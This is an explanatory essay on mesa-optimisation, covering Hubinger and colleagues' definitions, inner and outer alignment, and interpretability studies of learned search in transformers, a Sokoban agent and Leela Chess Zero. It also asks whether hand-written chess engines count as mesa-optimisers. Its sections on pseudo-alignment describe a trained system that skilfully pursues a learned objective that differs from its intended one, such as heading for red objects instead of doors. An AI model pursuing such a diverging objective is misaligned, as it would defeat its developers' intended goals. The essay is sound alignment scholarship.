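# Mesa-optimisation and hand-written optimisers: what counts as the base optimiser

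## Optimisers, base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that another optimiser produced. The term comes from AI safety research, where the usual case is a neural network that an automatic training process has tuned to do well at some task. The tuned network is a mesa-optimiser if it runs a search of its own, for instance by generating several plans and picking the one that scores best. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the word in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and most later discussion starts from their definitions. They worried that the network's criterion for searching, which training produced and nobody wrote down, might differ from the one the trainers had in mind.

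People also write optimisers by hand, such as chess engines, which are search programs. People disagree about whether such a program counts as a mesa-optimiser and, if it does, who or what takes the place of the training process. The disagreement depends on the exact wording of the definitions, which assume some knowledge of how training works.

A neural network has a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train one, engineers choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and start from random parameters. Gradient descent then computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss if the others stayed fixed, moves all of them a small step in those directions, and repeats this many times. The engineers also choose the general shape of the network, but they do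 not choose the algorithm that the trained parameters implement, and often do not know what it is.

### What makes something an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of options (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition, with possible parameter settings as the options and the loss as the objective. So does a planning algorithm, with plans as the options.

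A bottle cap is not an optimiser, although it dependably keeps water in a bottle, because it runs no search. Its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water, so the designer is the optimiser and the cap is what was optimised. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to distinguish a system's purpose from its goal, which people often treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. A system's purpose is what somebody or something has optimised it to do. Its goal, if it has one, is what the system itself optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense. An image classifier's purpose is to make few errors, because training optimised it to do that, but classifiers generally do no optimising themselves and so have no goal.

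The bottle cap comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski. The post argues against definitions based only on effects, under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were missing or did something random. The cap passes that test. Filan conceded that the example was not overwhelming, because a different definition based on effects excludes the cap, which is easier to describe as a rigid object than as something pursuing an end. So he added a more complicated example, his liver. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave him much richer. The test therefore implies that his liver optimises his bank balance,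 which nobody believes.

He later raised the opposite objection, that the same test misses some optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a device from moral philosophy in which a person is responsible for an act although they could not have done otherwise. If a backup would have brought about the same result, removing the optimiser changes nothing, even though it was optimising.

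### Three maze solvers

Suppose there are three systems that find their way out of mazes.

The first is a hand-written path-finding program. It marks every square one step from the entrance, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit. It then follows the marks back to find the shortest route.

The second, the wall-follower, is a neural network. Gradient descent trained it on thousands of mazes with a reward for reaching the exit, and its parameters now implement a simple rule of keeping the wall on the left and continuing to move. It never compares one route with another.

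The third, the searching network, had the same training and reward, but its parameters ended up implementing a search. It builds an internal representation of the maze, generates candidate routes, scores them and follows the best.

All three are idealised, and a real network might well mix habits with some search. But by the definition above, the path-finding program and the searching network are optimisers, and the wall-follower is not, even if it escapes many mazes.

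### One optimiser above another

The remaining terms describe how one optimiser can act on another system. The table's definitions follow the glossary of Hubinger and colleagues, and its last column applies them to the two trained networks.

| Term | Definition | In the maze case |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimiser | An optimiser that searches through algorithms according to some objective | Gradient descent |
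| Base objective | The criterion by which the base optimiser selects among algorithms | Reward for reaching the exit |
| Learned algorithm | The algorithm a base optimiser finds, whether or not it performs optimisation itself | Whatever the finished network computes, wall-following or search |
| Mesa-optimiser | A learned algorithm that is itself an optimiser | The searching network |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion by which the mesa-optimiser selects among its own outputs or plans | Whatever scores the routes inside the searching network |
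| Meta-optimiser | A system whose task is to produce or tune a base optimiser | A program that adjusts gradient descent's step size |

Both trained networks are therefore learned algorithms, but only the searching network is a mesa-optimiser, so the wall-follower has no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean the whole network, considered as an algorithm of a particular type, rather than a small agent that has grown somewhere inside it.

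They also write the relation between the two objectives as a formula, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the best possible policy for its own objective (a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation):

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

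Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy. The right-hand part describes the network: with its parameters fixed, it picks the policy that scores highest on the mesa-objective. The left-hand part describes training, which picks the parameters whose resulting policy scores highest on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects the left-hand part only through the policy, so two quite different mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in the training mazes result in exactly the same score on the base objective.

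"Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser sits one level above the base optimiser and a mesa-optimiser one level below. People set up a meta-optimiser to find a better training process, so its task is optimisation itself. A mesa-optimiser can arise from training on any task, such as solving mazes, if searching helps with that task. Hubinger and colleagues grant that a base optimiser found by meta-optimisation is a learned optimiser of a sort, but they treat it as a separate subject. The labels are relative. In a chain of AI services that build other services, they write, a service in the middle could be a meta-optimiser with respect to the service below it and a mesa-optimiser with respect to the one above.

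### The earlier name

The idea of mesa-optimisation is older than the term. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, traces it to a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003 and has since reprinted in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI*. Dai asked why human brains no longer serve the genes that produced them, and what the builders of a friendly AI might learn from this. Eliezer Yudkowsky later named the phenomenon in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which the wiki dates to "probably" 2016. He described how heavy optimisation pressure on a system can turn it into an optimiser, and proposed calling the result a "daemon" of whatever had applied the pressure. In this usage, humans are daemons of natural selection.

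Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term "daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and so, they wrote, carried potentially misleading anthropomorphic connotations. The word suggests a creature with a will, but the definition requires only a search and an objective. Readers kept taking another early name, "inner optimiser", to mean a subsystem inside the network.

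### Why the definition looks inside

Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained why it doesn't define optimisers by what they do in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research that Filan hosts. Such a definition would seem easier, because nobody would have to examine a network's internals to classify it.

Hubinger's main reason is that the candidates cannot be told apart by their behaviour during training. If every training maze has its entrance and exit on the outer wall, the wall-follower and the searching network both get out every time and collect full reward. If the exit is instead in the middle of a maze, on a block of walls that touches nothing else, the wall-follower can go round the outside for ever, while the searching network reaches the exit, provided its search copes with the new layout. Anyone who had watched the two only in training would have had no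 grounds for expecting this difference, and he thinks how a system behaves in new situations is the thing worth predicting.

The second reason is that a definition by behaviour does not help to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimiser. When many algorithms fit the training data equally well, the outcome depends on the training process's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. One of these seems to be a bias towards simplicity, which is a property of the algorithm and cannot be read off its behaviour. The 2019 paper gives an example about mazes. A turn-by-turn route through one long maze takes a lot of description, while a general procedure for finding a path through any maze takes little. A base optimiser that favours short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general procedure even if it only ever trained on the one maze. Estimating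 how probable that is requires knowing what an optimiser looks like inside and how simple it is.

Filan objected that the behavioural notion should be easier to reason with, since gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and researchers could say little about the internals of networks. Hubinger agreed with the premise and called it a problem with how machine learning is done. He again argued that many algorithms tie when selected on behaviour, and that something else determines which one results. That seems right, though a description of behaviour would be enough for someone who cared only about the training mazes.

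The paper calls the objective that a system appears to optimise its *behavioural objective*. More formally, this is the objective that a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Arguably everything has one, though some are useless, such as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. OpenAI Five was a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. The agents clearly behaved as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed, though nobody had checked, that internally they were mostly a collection of heuristics with no coherent objective.

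Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to judge whether a given model meets the structural definition of a mesa-optimiser, because there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser and because people could see little of what happens inside networks. In a later review of his own post, Filan said that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had produced a definition that refers to a system's mechanism and avoids his counterexamples. He had offered part of one, which counts gradient ascent (gradient descent run uphill) as optimisation because each step visibly improves the objective a bit. The underlying worry is about systems that steer coherently towards something unsafe, and in a footnote to the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

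In the interview, Filan raised a case that shows why "necessary" is in doubt. A giant table could list, for every possible maze, the route the searching network would have taken. The table performs no search, so it is not an optimiser, but it would act identically and be just as dangerous if the routes were dangerous. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to produce such a table because it would be enormous. That may well be true, and it supports using the definition as a guide to what training will probably produce, but something outside the definition could still do the same harm.

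### Outer and inner alignment

Distinguishing between the objectives also helps distinguish the ways a trained system can go wrong. Its developers express their intended goal as a base objective, and training may then produce a mesa-optimiser with its own mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call agreement between the intended goal and the base objective *outer alignment*, and agreement between the base objective and the mesa-objective *inner alignment*.

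The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, it gives the same scores as a second objective, which scores 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The agent is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and there are red objects that are not doors. If it heads for the blue doors, its mesa-objective still matches the base objective, and the paper calls it *robustly aligned*. If it skilfully navigates to the red objects, it is *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective matched the base objective in the training mazes but not in the new ones.

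That is a failure of inner alignment, because the reward for doors was not at fault. Outer alignment would fail if the builders wanted the agent to leave the building and wrongly assumed that rewarding it for reaching doors would be enough. An agent that stopped at the door of a broom cupboard would then satisfy the base objective perfectly without doing what the builders wanted. Matching the mesa-objective to the base objective would not help, because the base objective itself would be wrong.

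A system can also fail because it lacks capability. On AXRP, Hubinger used a variant in which a green arrow marks the exit of each small training maze, and the agent later meets larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. The agent may go to the exit, go to the arrow, or get lost because its skill at mazes did not carry over to the larger size. Going to the arrow takes as much skill as going to the exit, so in a powerful system pseudo-alignment is more worrying than getting lost. The wall-follower circling its detached block of walls is also a capability failure. It has no mesa-objective, so strictly there is nothing in it to be inwardly aligned or misaligned.

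### The program that somebody wrote

The path-finding program still does not fit the scheme. It is clearly an optimiser, because it searches through routes for the shortest one and that criterion is explicit in its code. To be a mesa-optimiser, it must also be a learned algorithm, meaning one that a base optimiser found by searching through algorithms. The programmer may have carried out a very similar search by thinking of a few methods, trying one and replacing it with a better one.

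The 2019 paper can be read as either including or excluding the programmer as a base optimiser. It calls the designer of a bottle cap an optimiser because the designer searched through possible tools, and a programmer searches through possible programs in much the same way. But the paper also says that it will generally treat the base optimiser as a straightforward algorithm, not as an intelligent agent that chooses to create another, though some of its points apply in that case too. It also describes the mesa-objective as something the programmers do not specify directly, whereas the programmer of the path-finding program did specify its objective. The title of a later post, *The human's role in mesa optimization*, refers to this unresolved question.

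In the interview, Filan imagined a maze program that he had written badly, and called it a mesa-optimiser "because I did some optimization to come up with this program". A variable named as the utility holds the length of the path, and a function named as the maximiser minimises it, so the program finds the shortest path although its labels indicate the longest. Filan asked what the program's mesa-objective was. Hubinger said it was the negative of the labelled one, because the objective depends on what the code does, not on what its variables are called. He didn't object to the word "mesa-optimiser", but this is weak evidence that he accepted it, because the question was about the objective.

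## Optimisers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues devised the concept of a mesa-optimiser for search procedures that nobody wrote, and comparing the path-finding program with some of these makes it easier to judge. In 2019 they had no clear example and expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed, so they argued from theory about when training would produce it. Researchers have since looked inside several small networks and found something like a search, though they disagree about how well it fits the definition.

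### Why training might favour search

A base optimiser can make a network behave well either by tuning the network's responses in advance or by producing an algorithm that works out what to do in each new situation. Hubinger and colleagues measure both in bits of optimisation power. Each bit halves the space of possible policies, so an optimiser that narrows 1,024 candidates down to one has applied ten bits.

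In their toy model, training has a fixed budget of bits to divide between the two:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \quad \text{with} \quad P - f(x) \geq 0$$

P is the total optimisation power that the base optimiser applies, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. N is the number of different instances in the environment (different mazes, say), each of which needs a completely different policy. The learned algorithm applies x bits of optimisation power to each instance it meets, and the base optimiser must use f(x) of its power to produce an algorithm that can do this. The base optimiser uses the remainder, P − f(x), for tuning, which it has to spread over all N instances. The learned algorithm can direct its whole search at the current instance, so x is not divided by N. The best choice, x*, is the value of x that maximises the total power applied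 to each instance.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of inner search takes 50 of them, so f(x) = 50x. With 10 instances, each gets a total of 100 − 4x bits. Any search lowers this total, so the best x is 0 and every instance gets 100 bits from tuning alone. With 100 instances, each gets a total of 10 + 0.5x bits. More search always helps, so x rises until all 1,000 bits are used, at x = 20. Each instance then gets 20 bits, compared with 10 without inner search. The switch comes at N = 50, where one bit of search uses as much of P as one bit of tuning for every instance.

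The switch is this abrupt only because f(x) is linear. If f(x) were x², the best amount of search would be N/2, up to the limit set by the budget, so 5 bits of search would already be worthwhile with 10 instances. In both cases, search becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Probably the most questionable is that the instances have nothing in common. Keeping the wall on the left works in many mazes, and training has to produce that habit only once, so the N that matters may be far smaller than the number of mazes. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since one can count instances at several levels of detail. They also assume that the amount of optimisation needed to produce a search does not depend on N, because optimisation is a general algorithm that looks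 much the same everywhere, and they grant that this is only roughly true. A network also has limited computing power when it runs. If it could do only 10 bits of search per instance, the best total with 100 instances would be 15 bits instead of 20.

The model also leaves out whether training can reach a search algorithm. Gradient descent takes small steps, each of which has to improve the score almost immediately, and a partial search algorithm may not improve it. The paper calls this problem *reachability*. It also lists other influences. A penalty on running time should favour heuristics worked out in advance, while memory that lets the network store intermediate results should favour search. If engineers supply a search by hand, as they did with AlphaZero's tree search, the network has less need for its own.

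The paper guessed that if an ordinary network could learn to play chess well without such help, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. These models read a sequence of items, called tokens, and predict the next one. They show *in-context learning*, meaning they get better at a new task when the input contains a few examples of it, although none of their parameters change. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed that a transformer can do this by running its own gradient descent while it reads.

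They trained small transformers on artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, a hidden linear rule produces each item from the one before, and the network has to work out the rule from the items it has already read. Their hypothesis was that it fits a linear model Φ to those items by reducing this loss:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\rVert^2$$

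Here s with a subscript is the item at that place in the sequence, and the loss adds up the squared errors that Φ makes in predicting each item from the previous one. Suppose the network starts from a first guess Φ₀. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes its prediction for the next item by

$$\eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \left(s_{t'+1} - \Phi_0 s_{t'}\right)\left(s_{t'}^{\top} s_t\right)$$

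The first bracket is a past error, and the second measures how well the item that led to that error lines up with the current item. The whole expression is therefore a weighted sum over earlier tokens, which is what a transformer's attention layers compute. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified layer, with the right parameters, performs this step exactly.

Such a proof does not show that training will find those parameters. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that most theoretical work on the subject concerns what transformers can express. But von Oswald and colleagues also trained the networks and inspected them. The single-layer networks had learned to implement the one-step algorithm almost exactly, as both their parameters and their predictions showed.

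Deeper networks were harder to interpret. Von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) with an expression that had only 16, with almost no loss in performance. They found it difficult to interpret that expression as gradient descent, so they turned to probes, which are simple models trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the next item in the sequence more accurately at each successive layer, as expected if each layer improves the prediction. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, prediction error fell as the sequence grew longer, almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of their own algorithm. The match is more impressive because they had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks.

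These results concern small networks and artificial data. Theorists have since gone beyond linear rules, for example in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), but their work does not establish whether a large language model learns from its prompt in this way.

A further test by von Oswald and colleagues bears on the mesa-objective. They gave the trained networks a different task, a list of inputs each followed by its correct answer. The networks improved as the list grew, but less than they could have. In training, every item had helped to predict the next, so the networks also fitted a connection between each answer and the unrelated input after it. This is a bit like the agent that heads for red things because the doors were red in training, although here it only reduces accuracy.

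### Whether a least-squares loss counts as an objective

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the game Sokoban, accepts that transformers may minimise a regression loss but objects that this "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". That is fair, but the 2019 definition doesn't require agency. Ordinary gradient descent counts as an optimiser under that definition, and it isn't an agent either.

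It is less clear whether the loss is represented inside the network, as the definition requires. The one-layer construction computes the past errors and the change that would reduce them, but not the value of the loss. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't need that value either, only the gradient, so anyone who excludes the transformer for this reason has to explain why gradient descent still counts as an optimiser. They could answer that training code contains the loss written out and software derives the gradient from it, whereas the transformer contains only the derivative, but this difference seems a weak basis for the concept.

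There is a better case for denying that a single layer searches, because it applies one formula once and never has a second candidate to compare with the first. Several layers in a row come closer to searching because each improves on the previous layer's result. Filan's partial definition counts gradient ascent as optimisation for the same reason.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a rival interpretation, in which transformers perform Bayesian inference, working out which rule probably produced the sequence. In the linear case the two interpretations can coincide, because the Φ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large values is also the most probable Φ, given suitable assumptions about which rules are likely in advance. The same arithmetic can then be described as either optimisation or inference, which is awkward for a definition that is meant to depend on which algorithm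 a system runs.

von Oswald and colleagues also use the word a little differently. They call the mechanism inside the network a mesa-optimiser, whereas Hubinger and colleagues mean the whole network. By "mesa" they want to stress that the network acquired the mechanism in training and that nobody built it in.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so one wrong push into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In 2019 Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays it very well. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it carries its internal state from one move to the next. According to the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, this kind of memory should favour search. Training is *model-free*, meaning that the network gets rewards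 for its play but is given no simulator of the game and no search procedure.

The first signs of planning were in the agent's behaviour. Guez and colleagues found that it solved 4.7% more levels when they showed it the opening position ten times before it had to move. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported that the agent often paused for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changed faster during those pauses.

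A set of complicated habits might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained probes to read from the network, for each square of the grid, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. When they drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time.

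To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short one. They altered its internal activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they did this in the third layer, the player walked the long way round in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. Alterations of the same size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

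Their evidence for evaluation is weaker, consisting mostly of examples in which a direct route appears, turns out to be blocked, and is replaced by a longer one. These examples suggest that something checks the plans, but they don't show what.

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the missing mechanism by examining the parameters directly. They found that 59 channels (grids of numbers that match the squares of the board) store the plan. Thirty of these each represent one direction of movement, and the other 29 combine two or more directions. Erasing what the 59 channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Certain sets of parameters extend a route one square at a time, with a bias towards going straight on unless something is in the way. A wall produces a negative value, which travels back along the route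 and deletes its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main components.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. The part of their claim about search looks strong, because the network builds alternative routes, discards the bad ones and picks from the rest, using a procedure that no programmer wrote.

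The objective half is more complicated. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a route's signal to a value function, an internal estimate of how good an action is, but point out that signal strength differs from the training reward. The player loses 0.1 points per step, but the signals do not record a route's length. The network still tends to choose shorter routes, because routes grow at a fixed speed and a short one usually connects first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

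So part of what the network optimises is not explicitly represented anywhere inside it, and under a strict reading of the definition that might disqualify it. But the path-finding program also finds its shortest route by spreading out one step at a time and stopping when it reaches the exit, although it does record the number of steps. If the order in which routes arrive can serve as an objective in the program, it is hard to see why it can't in the network. The main limits are that the network is small and plays one game on a grid, and that Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of its channels.

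### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, without the tree search. In a single pass, the network turns a position into a probability for every legal move, and it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. This comes close to the case that Hubinger and colleagues had speculated about.

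Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. Each has one best line of play: a first move, the opponent's reply, a third move and sometimes more. They then replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position, to see which squares mattered. The square where the first move lands mattered, as one would expect, but so did the square where the third move lands, though that move was still two turns away. Replacing the activity on that square in the tenth layer lowered the probability of the right move, on average, from, say, 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the square where the two positions differed, no other square had nearly as large an effect.

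They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting the single number that controls this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, sharply reduced the right move's chances in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

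A search has to compare options, so looking ahead is not enough to count as search. Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play in each puzzle, and said they had not tested whether the network compares several. They had also picked puzzles in which look-ahead was likely.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether the network compares alternative lines. On 609 puzzles with a plausible alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to represent both. Cruz also found look-ahead to the fifth move and faint signs of it to the seventh. But the mechanism varies with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less elsewhere. In some types of puzzle,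 no single head stood out. A general tree search would presumably treat these positions more alike, so the network may have learned several specialised forms of look-ahead.

### When heuristics overrule the search

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that the network gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output did not. They call these forgotten puzzles.

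The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In most cases the network dropped the right move only at the last step of the last layer. It usually chose a quiet move instead, whereas the right move was typically a check or a capture, often as part of a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

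They also checked whether the base objective was at fault. The network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training would have rewarded the right answer if these positions had come up. Most likely they never did, and a preference that suits ordinary games carried over to positions where it does harm. The preference does help in ordinary games, since the last layer added about 600 rating points in a tournament between layers. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one network, and they do not know exactly how it implements the preference.

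It is unclear from the definition whether such a mixture counts as an optimiser. If only part of the system has to search, Leela's network probably qualifies, given Cruz's results. But Hubinger and colleagues wanted the label because they expected a mesa-optimiser's objective to determine its behaviour, and in the forgotten puzzles something else did. If the search has to determine the output, the network is an optimiser only in some positions.

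Classical chess engines use rules of thumb to score positions and decide which lines to follow, and nobody doubts that they search, so using heuristics cannot by itself disqualify Leela's network as an optimiser. The difference is that an engine's rules of thumb feed into the search that picks the move, whereas in Leela's network a rule of thumb can overrule the move that look-ahead found.

The forgotten puzzles are also hard to place among the kinds of failure that Hubinger and colleagues describe. An earlier layer found the right move, so the network does not lack the skill to find it. The network is also not clearly pursuing a different goal with skill, as the agent that heads for red objects does. A slight preference for safety is hardly a goal, and nothing suggests that the network searches for ways to satisfy it.

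## Hand-written optimisers and the requirement of learning

In a classical chess engine, people wrote both the search and the rules for scoring positions, so no part of it came from training. Such engines are the usual example in arguments about whether hand-written programs count as mesa-optimisers.

Such an engine has two main parts. An evaluation function gives each position a number, for instance by counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracting the opponent's total. A search procedure then looks a fixed number of moves ahead:

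$$V_0(s) = e(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \max_{m} \left[-V_{d-1}(s_m)\right]$$

Here e(s) is the evaluation of position s for the player whose turn it is, s_m is the position after move m, and V_d is the value of a position when the engine looks d moves ahead. The minus sign is needed because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the player's loss.

Suppose material is level and the engine can either take a knight with its queen or make a quiet move. If it looks one move ahead, it scores the capture at +3 and the quiet move at 0, so it takes the knight. If it looks two moves ahead, it finds that the opponent can then take the queen, which lowers the capture's score to −6. It now chooses the quiet move, provided the opponent has nothing to take after that. Real engines work on the same principle, but they have much more detailed evaluation functions and skip lines that cannot affect the result.

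The argument for calling the engine a mesa-optimiser has three premises:

1. A chess engine is an optimiser.
2. The programmer who wrote it is also an optimiser, one that searches among algorithms.
3. If an optimiser that searches among algorithms finds another optimiser, the one it finds is a mesa-optimiser.

If all three premises are true, the engine is a mesa-optimiser and the programmer is its base optimiser. The same would be true of the path-finding program, and probably of most software that plans routes or draws up timetables. The premise about the programmer depends on what people do when they write programs, while the other two depend mostly on what the definitions mean.

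### Whether the engine is an optimiser

The engine searches through lines of play, and its objective is written out in its code, so it seems to fit the definition easily. Hubinger and colleagues also use the word "optimizer" for searches that people built. They describe TreeQN, a learning agent with a tree search built into its design, as "an optimizer by design". They write that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi involve "explicitly making an optimizer".

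Suppose, however, that somebody publishes only the search procedure, as a function in a software library. Its users have to supply a position and an evaluation function. If they supply the piece count above, the procedure looks for moves that win material, and if they reverse the sign of the count, it looks for moves that lose material. Until somebody supplies an evaluation function, it has no objective, and it is not obvious that it is an optimiser.

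Commenters on LessWrong have argued about the same problem with gradient descent. One pointed out that gradient descent optimises whatever function it receives, so a definition that required a single fixed objective would exclude it. But the 2019 definitions do count gradient descent as an optimiser, since otherwise nothing it produced could be a mesa-optimiser.

The commenter replied that "gradient descent" can mean two things. One is a general procedure, GD(f, o), which takes something to improve, f, such as a network, and an objective, o. The other is the procedure with o fixed, which takes only f. The commenter held that only the second is an optimiser in the 2019 sense, because it makes no sense to talk about a "base objective" without a fixed objective. People use one name for both without much confusion because the objective normally stays the same throughout a training run.

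The reply seems right about the definition, which requires an objective represented inside the system. The library function has no objective until a caller supplies one. A finished chess engine includes its own evaluation function, so it still qualifies as an optimiser.

The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. The path-finding program receives the position of the exit as part of its input maze, so part of what it aims at comes from outside. Its objective could still be described as fixed, namely to take the fewest steps to wherever the exit is, but by the same reasoning general gradient descent has the fixed objective of lowering whatever function its caller supplies. Identifying objectives was meant to help predict behaviour, and an objective like that doesn't help predict what the procedure will do until somebody calls it.

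If only the version with an objective counts, it is also less clear who made the optimiser. The author of the search library did the difficult work, but someone else might have produced the optimiser by adding one line that passes in an evaluation function. The two may never have met, which makes it harder to treat "the programmer" as a single searcher who found the engine.

The same commenter used the distinction to argue that GPT-4 is not a mesa-optimiser, since it can optimise for different targets depending on context and has no fixed objective of its own. The commenter did not examine what the network computes, which determines whether this is true. If it is true, a classical chess engine meets this part of the definition better than a large language model does, although only the language model was produced by training.

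### What the 2019 wording supports

The text gives good support to the claim that any optimiser found by a search among algorithms is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues write that mesa-optimisation occurs when a base optimiser "finds a model that is itself an optimizer", and they put no limit here on how the base optimiser searches. In their formula relating the two objectives, training picks the parameters θ that lead to the best policy. The formula would work just as well if θ stood for a program's text and a person picked it.

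The glossary defines learned algorithms as the algorithms that a base optimiser is searching through, so even the candidates that the base optimiser rejects are learned algorithms. The word "learned" adds no condition of its own, so it does not exclude the engine, even though nobody would normally say that a programmer's code was learned. The glossary's definition of a base optimiser does not mention training either, so taken literally, the two definitions make the third premise true.

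This is hard to dismiss as loose drafting. When Filan praised the glossary at the start of the AXRP interview, Hubinger replied that he and his coauthors had worked hard on it and that defining terms was one of their aims.

Popular explanations can be broader still. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a blog post for general readers, describes a mesa-optimiser as "an optimizer one level down from you". The phrase leaves out learning, so a programmer who took "you" literally would conclude that any optimiser they wrote was a mesa-optimiser. However, the post then uses evolution as its example, not programming.

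Much of the rest of the 2019 paper, however, suggests that a mesa-optimiser has to be learned. The abstract introduces mesa-optimisation as the situation in which a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimiser. The introduction begins by observing that people who do machine learning don't program each parameter by hand, then states that the programmers do not specify the mesa-objective directly. A later passage makes the stronger claim that practitioners control the base objective but "cannot directly specify" the mesa-objective. Someone who writes a chess engine, by contrast, directly specifies the engine's objective by writing the evaluation function.

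It is hard to know how much weight to give the remark about programmers. An evaluation function fits the paper's definition of a mesa-objective, since the engine uses it to choose moves. Hubinger and colleagues were taking machine learning for granted, and the remark reads more like an observation about that setting than an extra condition. They also left it out of the glossary.

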